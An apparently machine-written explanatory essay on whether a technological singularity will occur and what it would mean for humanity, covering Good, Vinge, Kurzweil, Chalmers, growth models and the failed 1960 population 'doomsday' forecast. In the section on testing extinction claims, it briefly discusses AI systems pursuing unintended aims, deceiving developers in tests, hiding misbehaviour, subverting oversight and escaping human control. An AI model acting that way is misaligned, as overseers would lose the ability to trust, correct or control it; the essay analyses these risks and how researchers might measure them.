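# Whether a technological singularity will occur, and whether it would end humanity or make it irrelevant

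## What a technological singularity is, and the outcomes in question

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology advances too fast for people to follow or direct. In most accounts, it starts with artificial intelligence (AI). Once machines can design better machines, each generation might produce its successor sooner than the last. The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a function or a theory stops giving sensible answers, such as the centre of a black hole. The two main questions are whether such a period will come and whether people would then die out, lose their importance, or keep some influence over events.

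### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The obituary discusses the idea only in that one sentence, which doesn't mention intelligent machines.

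The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". The paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

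The phrase "technological singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints his recollection of first using it on a panel in 1982, along with a passage from his January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine. In the column, Vinge was complaining partly as a novelist. He argued that intelligences greater than our own would make the future unintelligible, so a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

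*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant only faster ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. He also thought that Good had not addressed the disturbing part. Good had expected the machine to be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge replied that the machine would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

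The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and presented it optimistically. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he used the word for one event, the merging of people with AI through layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, and still expected it around 2045.

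### Three meanings of one word

By then the word "singularity" had several meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had tried to separate them in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he co-founded, and his distinctions still hold up.

In the sense associated with Kurzweil, the singularity is the steep end of a long acceleration. Each advance in technology speeds up the next, so change comes faster now than it did 500 years ago. The bold version of the claim adds that the curves are smooth enough to forecast from. In Vinge's sense, the singularity brings a world that nobody can foresee because minds greater than ours are shaping it, just as nobody can predict where a chess computer will move without playing at its level. In Good's sense, the singularity is a loop, now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better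 AI, which then helps to build still better AI.

The three ideas support one another in their modest forms, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their bold forms conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which contradicts Vinge, and that superhuman designers will progress at the same pace as human ones, which contradicts Good.

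This confusion matters more now that people who run AI companies say the singularity has begun or is near. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) quote this remark and reject it in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. By December Altman was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Sanders also notes that there is no agreed, measurable threshold for the singularity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind describes the present as "the foothills" of the singularity, according to Axios (2026), in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

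Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues in the lecture *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* that the singularity is in its early stages, because AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes by itself. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reserves the term for self-improvement that sustains itself without human help, and finds today's systems nowhere near it. Because they define the term differently, they could agree about everything AI did in 2026 and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

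From here on, "technological singularity" means a period in which technology advances too fast for people to follow or direct. This is close to Kurzweil's sense, but the requirement that people be unable to keep up comes from Vinge. "Intelligence explosion" keeps Good's meaning, a dramatic speed-up of AI progress caused by AI systems building better AI systems. It is the main proposed route to a singularity.

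*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), applies the word to the intelligence explosion itself. But it helps to separate the explosion from its effect, because an explosion might stop after a few rounds and leave a world that people can keep up with. And Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could also arrive through brain-computer interfaces or biology. The definition used here also leaves out Vinge's stronger claim, that nothing can be known about what follows a singularity, because if that were true, there would be no point in asking what happens to people afterward.

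Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers suggests a gap at least as wide as the one between the cleverest human and a mouse. Compute is the hardware and processing time used to train, test and run AI systems. An intelligence explosion might or might not need more of it. Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Its paper *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates a software intelligence explosion, which better algorithms, code and data could drive alone, from explosions that also need better chips or AI-driven improvements in chip production.

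### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the dispute is about how AI capability would grow over time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the usual model, in which AI capability grows at a rate proportional to that capability raised to some power. If the power is zero, capability has no effect on its own growth and rises by the same amount every year, which is linear growth. If the power is one, capability rises by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If the power is above one, the percentage itself keeps rising. This is hyperbolic growth, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

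All three curves in the table start at 1, with an initial growth rate of 0.1 units per year. The hyperbolic column uses an exponent of 2.

| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 50 | 6 | 148 | none |

After one year no realistic measurement could distinguish the curves, but their doubling times differ. The linear curve takes ten years to double and another twenty to double again. The exponential curve always doubles about every seven years. The hyperbolic curve doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in fifteen months, and it doubles infinitely many times within the decade.

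Kurzweil bases his case mostly on exponential growth, and *The Six Epochs* places us near the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive. But an exponential curve has no real knee, because the apparent bend moves when the axes are rescaled. An exponential trend therefore can't date the singularity without some further threshold, such as the point at which people can no longer keep up.

Hardly anyone takes literally the date at which a hyperbola becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anybody working in the field expects a real quantity to do so. Modellers treat the date as a sign that the model must break down sometime before then, as physicists do with a singularity in their equations. Energy runs out, or some other limit slows growth, and the apparent runaway turns out to be the lower half of an S-curve. Modellers claim only that a hyperbola might fit the facts for a while. Even a short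 period could cover an enormous range. In the table, capability rises from 10 to 100 in nine-tenths of the tenth year. Chalmers also accepts that physics sets limits, and adds that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them.

Growth can also outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. For example, squaring a number at each step gives 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, but every value is finite. Ord thinks an explosion is more likely to take this form, because each round of AI building better AI takes some time, and a finite-time singularity would require the length of the rounds to shrink towards zero. So a technological singularity doesn't require a mathematical one, because people could lose track of growth that stays finite.

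### What could become of people

Chalmers sees four options for humans in a world with AI beyond the human level: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, people live on with little or no contact with the AI systems, perhaps because one side has moved into a virtual world. Under inferiority, they share a world with the AI systems and interact with them as inferiors. Under integration, people become superintelligent themselves by enhancing their brains or moving their minds onto computers. Chalmers prefers integration. He suspects that inferiority may not be workable, given how much faster the AI systems would run, and thinks it would take away the significance of human lives.

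None of the four possibilities on the list quite describes unenhanced people staying in charge of machines smarter than they are. But Altman was asking for roughly that in December when, according to Sanders, he wanted limits on AI so that people remain "in control of the future".

Two of the bad outcomes need exact definitions. The first, human extinction, is the death of every human being. A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, and neither would one that left a single village alive. The definition is harder to apply if everyone has been uploaded to a computer and the last biological body has died. Whether anyone survived would then depend on whether an uploaded copy of a person is the same person, a philosophical question that no observation could settle.

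Human irrelevance is a state in which people are alive but their work, votes and choices no longer much affect what happens. It most resembles the outcome Chalmers calls inferiority. On the political side, Vinge reports a remark by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler that governments with such capable technology might decide they no longer need citizens.

Irrelevance would be harder to detect than extinction, but there would be signs of it. Human work would no longer matter if everyone stopped working for a month and the supply of goods barely changed. Votes would no longer matter if governments changed hands and policy stayed the same because governments no longer controlled the systems that carry it out. Finally, human choices would no longer matter if people couldn't halt or redirect the machines even when most of them wanted to. People whose work no longer mattered wouldn't be irrelevant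 if their votes and choices still did. Pensioners, for example, don't work, but politicians fear losing their votes. People could also be rich, healthy and entertained but still irrelevant, if their decisions had no effect. Irrelevance also comes in degrees. If a few hundred people commanded the machines, nearly everyone else would be irrelevant, although humanity as a whole would not.

### Why the two questions are separate

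Under the broader definition, whether a singularity will occur and what will happen to humanity are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. Some definitions combine them. Kurzweil's later book, for example, defines the singularity as the merging of people with AI, and a singularity in that sense could hardly leave people behind.

People could die out without a singularity. An asteroid or an engineered disease could kill everyone. So could misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its makers or users did not intend, if the system were powerful enough and nobody stopped it. The technology behind such a system might have developed at a pace that everyone could follow.

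Humanity could also become irrelevant gradually. Vinge described automation taking over increasingly high-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to a steadily smaller elite. He saw this as a symptom of the approaching singularity, but if it happened over a century, it could take away most people's influence without any single year seeming unusual.

Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty, and an end to the human race among the possible results of an intelligence explosion. Vinge imagined a future without such an explosion, in which machines never "woke up" and people would probably look back on the period as a golden age, but also as the end of progress.

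Even if technology in a singularity moves too fast for people to direct, they haven't necessarily lost their say by definition, though the questions do seem to overlap here. A passenger can choose where a plane goes without being able to fly it. Vinge thought a singularity unstoppable if it was possible at all, but he still believed that we have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". Kurzweil expects people to upgrade their own minds quickly enough to adapt. If the growth levels off, as it does on an S-curve, people might also catch up afterwards, and much would then depend on who or what had made the decisions in the meantime.

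## How the two questions can be tested

A claim about the future is falsifiable if some observation could count against it. No observation could count against "Machines will one day outthink us", because it sets no deadline. "Each doubling of AI capability in the next three years will take less time than the last" is falsifiable, provided somebody decides beforehand how to measure capability.

*Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 book edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, collects essays by supporters and critics. Accounts of the singularity disagreed so widely, even about whether it was an event or a period, that the editors doubted whether the idea was coherent. They asked contributors to restate it as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture" and sent them fifteen questions, including what exactly is accelerating and what could refute the hypothesis.

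Acceleration is hard to test because writers have measured it differently, by computations per dollar, economic output or the flow of energy through a system. One of these could speed up while another slowed down, so anyone who picks the measure after seeing the data could pick whichever one shows acceleration.

### Faith and extrapolation

In Eden and colleagues' volume, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared the intelligence explosion with the miracles of Christian doctrine, since both are momentous, unseen and remote in time. They argued that belief in such an event could rest on a proof from premises that nobody can reasonably doubt, or on evidence that makes the event probable. They found neither for the singularity, and concluded that its believers were fideists, people who hold a belief on faith. They did not conclude that the explosion won't happen.

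Their point about proof is fair. Even the first premise, that AI will reach the human level, isn't certain, because human minds might do something that no ordinary computer can. But Vinge pointed out in a reply to the chapter that hardly anyone forecasts engineering by deduction. He recommended laying out several scenarios and watching for the symptoms and benchmarks that go with each. The complaint about missing evidence is more serious, but it was about the evidence available in 2012, and people can recheck it as new evidence comes in.

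The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci attacked Chalmers's reasoning after hearing him lecture in New York. In an essay published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he set out the argument in three steps: there will soon be AI, then soon AI+, and then soon AI++, each "absent defeaters". Pigliucci objected that Chalmers had defined none of the three terms, had extrapolated from computing power without understanding what causes intelligence, and had left it to others to prove him wrong. When asked what a defeater was, Chalmers apparently allowed almost anything that people or nature could put in the way. Pigliucci thought this reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless proven false.

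The objection about defeaters seems right to the extent that Chalmers could blame any failure of the forecast on a defeater nobody had thought of. Listing the defeaters in advance and setting a date would fix this. The objection about definitions is weaker against Chalmers's published paper, where he at least specifies how large a gap superintelligence requires, although nobody has a scale for measuring it. Pigliucci also remarked that AI had made little progress after decades of attempts. That remark is now outdated, because AI systems do original work in mathematics and science.

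### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

A good test case for Pigliucci's warning about extrapolation is a famous one whose predicted date has passed. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and their tone was playful, but they used real data and the curve fitted it very well.

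In most species, they noted, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. People communicate, so they can form coalitions until humanity plays almost as one player in a game against nature. A larger population might then produce better technology, which would let the population grow faster still. They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the population N:

dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

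Here a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. If k is close to 1, growth is proportional to the square of the population, which is the hyperbolic case in the earlier table. Solving the equation gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date, t₀ is doomsday and K is another constant. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They got a t₀ of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, a K of 179 billion and a k of 0.99. The decimal .87 puts doomsday in mid-November. In words, the population is about 179 billion divided by the number of years left, so it roughly doubles every time the remaining time halves.

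The estimates typically differed from the curve by only 7 percent. The paper also noted that Charlemagne, using the same formula and the population figures of his own day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years and Napoleon within 30, and this kind of convergence makes a forecast look trustworthy.

In the middle of 2000, for example, 26.37 years remained. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 25.5, and dividing 179 billion by 25.5 gives the formula's result, 7.0 billion.

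| Middle of | Years left | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.37 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 56.37 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 2000 | 26.37 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 6.37 | 28.6 | about 7.9 |
| 2026 | 0.37 | 479 | 8.3 |

The actual population figures for 1960 and 1970 come from the World Bank series in FRED's *Population, Total for World*. The 2000 figure comes from GeoRank, and the 2026 projection comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The 2020 figure is an estimate based on the eight billion people that the UN recorded in November 2022, according to Iberdrola's *Evolution of the world population*.

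For more than thirty years the formula seemed, if anything, to underestimate population growth. Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" appeared in *Science* in 1987, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still put the population ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. By 2000 the population had fallen 12 percent below the formula's prediction. That gap could still have been noise, since it was less than twice the typical error. But the formula also predicted twelve billion people in 2011, when there were seven billion, and its figure for 2020 was more than three times the actual population. Even with doomsday moved to 2032, the late end of its error margin, the formula gives about 15 billion for 2020, nearly twice the real number.

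The problem with the formula was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The formula needs growth to speed up every year, from 1.5 percent in 1960 to more than 15 percent in 2020. Real growth peaked in 1963 at just over 2 percent a year and had fallen below 1 percent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). By the mid-1970s, growth was already below the rate the formula required. The population stayed on or above the formula's curve for roughly another two decades because it had built up a lead while growth was fast.

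The curve stopped fitting mainly because birth rates fell, according to the fact-checking network SEE Check (2024). Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed that better technology would keep producing more people, but people had fewer children even as technology improved. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* criticizes the model for leaving out finite resources. That criticism is fair for any curve that goes to infinity, but a shortage of resources wasn't the main reason growth slowed.

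The episode shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data and still fail if one part of the feedback loop behind it stops working. It doesn't refute the intelligence explosion, because no step in recursive self-improvement depends on how many children people want. Even a good fit may not determine the date. Mokslas plius found that a curve with doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17.

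### The record of dated forecasts

People have been predicting when the singularity will happen for more than a century. In a 1909 essay, the American writer Henry Adams divided history into ever shorter phases. Eden and colleagues report that, by his formulas, the sequence would end in about 2025. By the definition used here, that forecast has failed, because technology in 2025 was not moving too fast for people to follow or direct. Someone who agrees with Clark that the singularity has begun could call the forecast nearly right.

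I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his forecast was wrong, though a forecast made at slightly better than even odds can be wrong without having been unreasonable.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the 2030 deadline is still four years away. In the same paper he expected people to have the means of creating it within thirty years, which meant by 2023. That forecast is harder to score, because people could argue that the means existed by then but nobody had yet put them together.

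Neither of Kurzweil's two main forecasts has been settled yet. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives them as 2029 for an AI that can do everything any human being can do, and 2045 for the singularity, when people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold. The 2029 forecast is well suited to testing, because a single human ability that AI still lacked at the end of that year would refute it. The 2045 forecast may remain undecided even in 2046 unless someone develops a unit for measuring such an increase in intelligence.

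The predicted dates were wrong, which should lower confidence in the methods that produced them. The misses are weaker evidence against Good's loop, which begins only when machines become better than people at designing machines. No such machine existed in 2000, so the loop had not yet been tested.

### How soon anyone could detect an explosion

It would help to detect an explosion before it was over, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much evidence that would take. In its model, AI capability jumps with each improvement, and improvements arrive at random times. The average wait for the next improvement stays constant under steady exponential growth, but in an explosion it shrinks by the same percentage after each improvement.

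The observer records the first n waits and then decides, once, whether progress is steady or accelerating. If the observer accepts a chance α of being wrong in either case, the number of improvements needed is approximately

n ≈ (12 × z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next. The value of z depends on α and is 1.645 for a 5 percent chance of error. The formula is most accurate when ℓ is small. The observer needs more improvements when the acceleration is weaker, but the number needed grows more slowly than the acceleration shrinks. If ℓ is an eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many improvements.

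The power is two-thirds because later waits provide more evidence. After k improvements the logarithm of the pace has shifted by k times ℓ, and the evidence in the next wait grows with the square of that shift. The total evidence from n waits is therefore proportional to ℓ²n³, and the observer can decide once it is large enough.

Suppose each improvement raises capability by 10 percent. How much this speeds up research depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, automated research outruns diminishing returns and progress accelerates. Li and colleagues use an r of 1.386 for illustration, and with their other settings the pace of research then grows as capability to the power 0.39. So ℓ is 0.39 times the natural logarithm of 1.1, or about 0.037, and each improvement raises the rate at which the next arrives by nearly 4 percent. For a 5 percent chance of error, the formula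 gives about 29 improvements, and the exact answer is 30.

Li and colleagues' model begins with capability growing at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. The first improvement takes 19 days on average, and the thirtieth takes about six. The observer can expect to reach a verdict after 11.4 months, when capability is 17 times its starting level. By then, about two-thirds of the explosion's duration has passed, and an average of 5.6 months remain before capability becomes infinite in the model.

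The result depends heavily on the size of the steps:

| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Improvements needed | Average months until the verdict | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in a few large jumps, the test result comes too late for most purposes. Suppose improvements double capability and a government needs a year to prepare its response. To have a 95 percent chance of being ready, it would have to begin while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. In the example, the doubling time is already 4.5 months at the start.

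These figures assume an observer who sees every real improvement as it happens, knows the exact starting pace, and knows how strong any acceleration would be. Nobody has that information about AI. An observer who doesn't know the starting pace may need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. In the 10 percent case, that would mean nearly fifty improvements, with less than three months left. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no test with a fixed number of observations can reliably detect it.

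It is also unclear what counts as one improvement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI system, in 372 groups of related results, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Someone counting new ideas could have recorded 722, 719 or 372. Outsiders see papers and model releases, often long after the work was done. Somebody inside a company might do better than the formula suggests, because they could have evidence it leaves out, such as how researchers spend their time.

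In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies collect this kind of evidence. Their fourteen measures include researchers' working time, the distribution of computing power and the share of research spending that goes to capital. They expect no measure to be reliable alone, but think that several together could make up for one another's weaknesses. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed separate tests for an approaching singularity, based on economic data.

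The model of Li and colleagues also shows why a forecast without a date is hard to refute. If r might be only slightly above 1, the expected wait for an explosion is infinite, even if one is certain to come. In one of their illustrations, which assumes that r is above 1, about 7 percent of explosions take more than ten years. Ten years without an explosion after the full automation of AI research would therefore be strong evidence against one, but a slow explosion would still be possible.

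### Testing claims about extinction and irrelevance

Human extinction poses a different problem, because no human could confirm that it had happened, though a machine might record it. People could still refute a prediction of extinction. For example, anyone alive in 2041 could refute the prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2040.

Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Every earlier prediction of human extinction has failed, but people can check that record only if humanity has survived, so they would find the same result whether the danger had been large or small.

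People can test the premises of the argument that AI will cause human extinction. The argument usually requires that developers build systems capable of overpowering humanity, that these systems pursue aims their makers didn't intend, and that people fail to correct them in time. It also requires that the systems have both a reason and a way to kill everybody, including people in remote places. Each premise implies events that people could observe well before extinction. For example, researchers can put today's systems in situations where deception would help them complete a task, and count how often they deceive.

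There may also be warning signs. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. To track it, they would record how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, how many errors escape human review, what AI systems have permission to do, and any subversion by AI systems. They would be especially concerned if companies gave AI more of the high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work.

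Such evidence has a serious weakness. Chan and colleagues note that if AI systems try to hide misbehavior, it could be hard to tell whether safety is improving. A system too weak to escape human control may also behave differently from one that could escape. We therefore learn more from a bad result than from a good one. If systems regularly deceive their developers in tests, that supports at least one premise, but if they never do, either they are safe or the test was too easy to recognize. Researchers would need further experiments to find out which.

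Human irrelevance is easier to test, because people would still be there to notice it. They could use the signs described earlier to check whether their work, votes and choices still affected what happened. But it is hard to tell whether people have lost a power or just aren't using it. If most people are content with the machines' decisions, no one may try to overrule them, and so no one would learn whether it was still possible. A government could find out by switching off or redirecting an important system from time to time, preferably while a failed attempt would still do little harm.

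### What no test can settle

Some disagreements, such as what intelligence is, would remain even if everyone had the same facts. Eden and colleagues note that IQ scores might become meaningless for minds far beyond ours, and Chalmers, in Pigliucci's account, fell back on an unspecified quantity called G. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by predicting whether machines will do specific tasks, such as designing a better AI system without human help. People could still dispute whether a machine that did every such task was truly intelligent. But the answer would hardly affect the two main questions, because a machine that did AI research better than people would speed up that research whether or not it counted as intelligent.

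The status of uploaded minds matters more, because it determines whether a world with only uploads left counts as human extinction. Experiments could show that each upload had the memories and character of the original person, and the upload would presumably insist that it was that person. People who think a person survives if their memory and character continue would say that humanity had survived. Their opponents could reply that a computer might run two copies of the same person, and that two separate people can't both be the original. Both sides would predict the same behavior from the uploads, so no experiment could decide between them.

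People also disagree about whether irrelevance would be bad. Someone who lived a long and happy life under wise machines might not miss having a say, just as many people today are glad to leave most decisions to others. One reply is that comfort that depends on others' goodwill can end if they withdraw it. That is partly a factual claim, and there is historical evidence about how people without power have fared. Another reply is that shaping one's own future is valuable in itself. A survey could measure how many people agree with this, but not whether they are right.

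## The case that an intelligence explosion will happen

I. J. Good argued for an intelligence explosion several years before his famous 1965 paper. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he said that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, people could use it to design a better one, and an explosion would clearly follow. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled it.

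### Good's argument

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how an intelligence explosion might happen. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who managed that could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the cost, and the level of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage he expected "explosive" progress, meaning far faster than any science had ever seen.

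The 1965 version, which Chalmers quotes, is more abstract. It starts with a machine defined as better than people at all intellectual work, including designing machines. On this argument, each machine would design a better one.

The first round of improvement follows almost from the definition. If people build a machine that is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than anything they can build, and so better than itself. Later rounds follow less easily, because each gain in intelligence has to produce enough additional design ability to keep the process going. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats this as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment".

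Good considered two ways the process might fail. A selfish machine might not design its own replacement, but he thought people could get around this by letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger. There might also be a limit to machine intelligence, but Good thought this unlikely. In an endnote, he suggested that human brains may have stopped growing for reasons that wouldn't apply to a machine, such as the risk that a bigger head would make a person top-heavy.

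Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, which was badly wrong, but his guess about the method was much better. In the 1965 abstract, he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers wanted to restate the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise they rejected. He uses "AI+" for AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument runs as follows:

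1. Equivalence: there will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. Extension: if there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. Absence of defeaters: nothing stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

If all four conditions hold, there will be superintelligence within a few centuries. Chalmers attaches the fourth condition to each of the other three, so he concludes only that superintelligence will arrive unless something of that kind prevents it.

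To support the equivalence premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate its workings closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The physicist Roger Penrose holds that no computer can emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that engineers might still build machines that use whatever physical process brains use. The philosopher John Searle holds that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behavior, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if it understood nothing.

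A journal later published 26 commentaries on the paper. In his response, Chalmers counted seven wholehearted skeptics and found that only three of them (Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky) had engaged with his premises in detail. Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers answered that he had allowed the rest of this century to simulate cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

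Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that our existence may be weak evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Even if it evolves on hardly any planets, anyone who asks the question must live on one where it did. Because of this objection to the evolutionary argument, Chalmers gave the argument a secondary role.

The extension premise depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. The standard way of making a human-level intelligence is biological reproduction, but Chalmers points out that getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original, though it might run faster. With machine learning, however, a better algorithm or more training usually gives a better system. Today's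 AI comes from machine learning, so the extension premise is better supported than it would be if emulation had become the leading approach.

The difficult premise is amplification, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. Intelligence would pass 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

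McDermott, a computer scientist, objected that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step in his series to have a minimum size, which excludes steps that keep shrinking. This answers the logical objection, but it doesn't show that machines could keep taking steps of that size, and Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument that they could. He suspects that his argument largely depends on the proportionality thesis, so he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

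Chalmers believes the thesis mainly because small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. The gap between Alan Turing and an average person was small on the scale of possible minds, but Turing could design a computer. Even if the thesis is false, Chalmers thinks faster thinking and greater numbers might have much the same effect. A being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years would be far beyond us, even if a human could have had each of its individual thoughts.

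Bringsjord argued that AI could never produce superintelligence, because an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers thought this limit was irrelevant, because mice, apes and Einstein could all belong to the same class, and nothing suggests that humans are near the top of it.

The form of Good's argument isn't enough by itself to show that an intelligence explosion will happen. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody in which a superteacher could teach even better teachers, who could teach better ones still, so there would be a "teaching explosion". The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but nobody expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the brain's capacity limits what teaching can do. Engineers have more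 room to improve machines than teachers have to improve pupils, because they can change a machine's hardware and algorithms.

The argument also doesn't require a general measure of intelligence. Chalmers needs only some ability that helps its owner create systems with more of that ability, and programming might be one. This ability is the quantity G that Pigliucci complained about. Other abilities would explode only if they rose with G, so an explosion might bring far better science without much more wisdom.

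Chalmers's published definition of a defeater is narrower than the one Pigliucci attacked. It covers disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of interest and active prevention. If machines kept trying to improve themselves but ran into diminishing returns, that would refute the amplification premise rather than count as a defeater. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines decide not to continue. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

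### Solomonoff's model

The speed of an explosion is a separate question. Chalmers quotes a simple calculation that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems do the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years. After ten doublings the machines run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the eleventh doubling takes 17 hours. In the same article, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later disowned both the estimate and the argument from hardware trends.

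The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out a more careful version in which money matters too. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is annual spending on AI researchers, scaled so that when R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff set A at 0.173 so that a community of constant size would double x every four years, roughly the trend he saw at the time.

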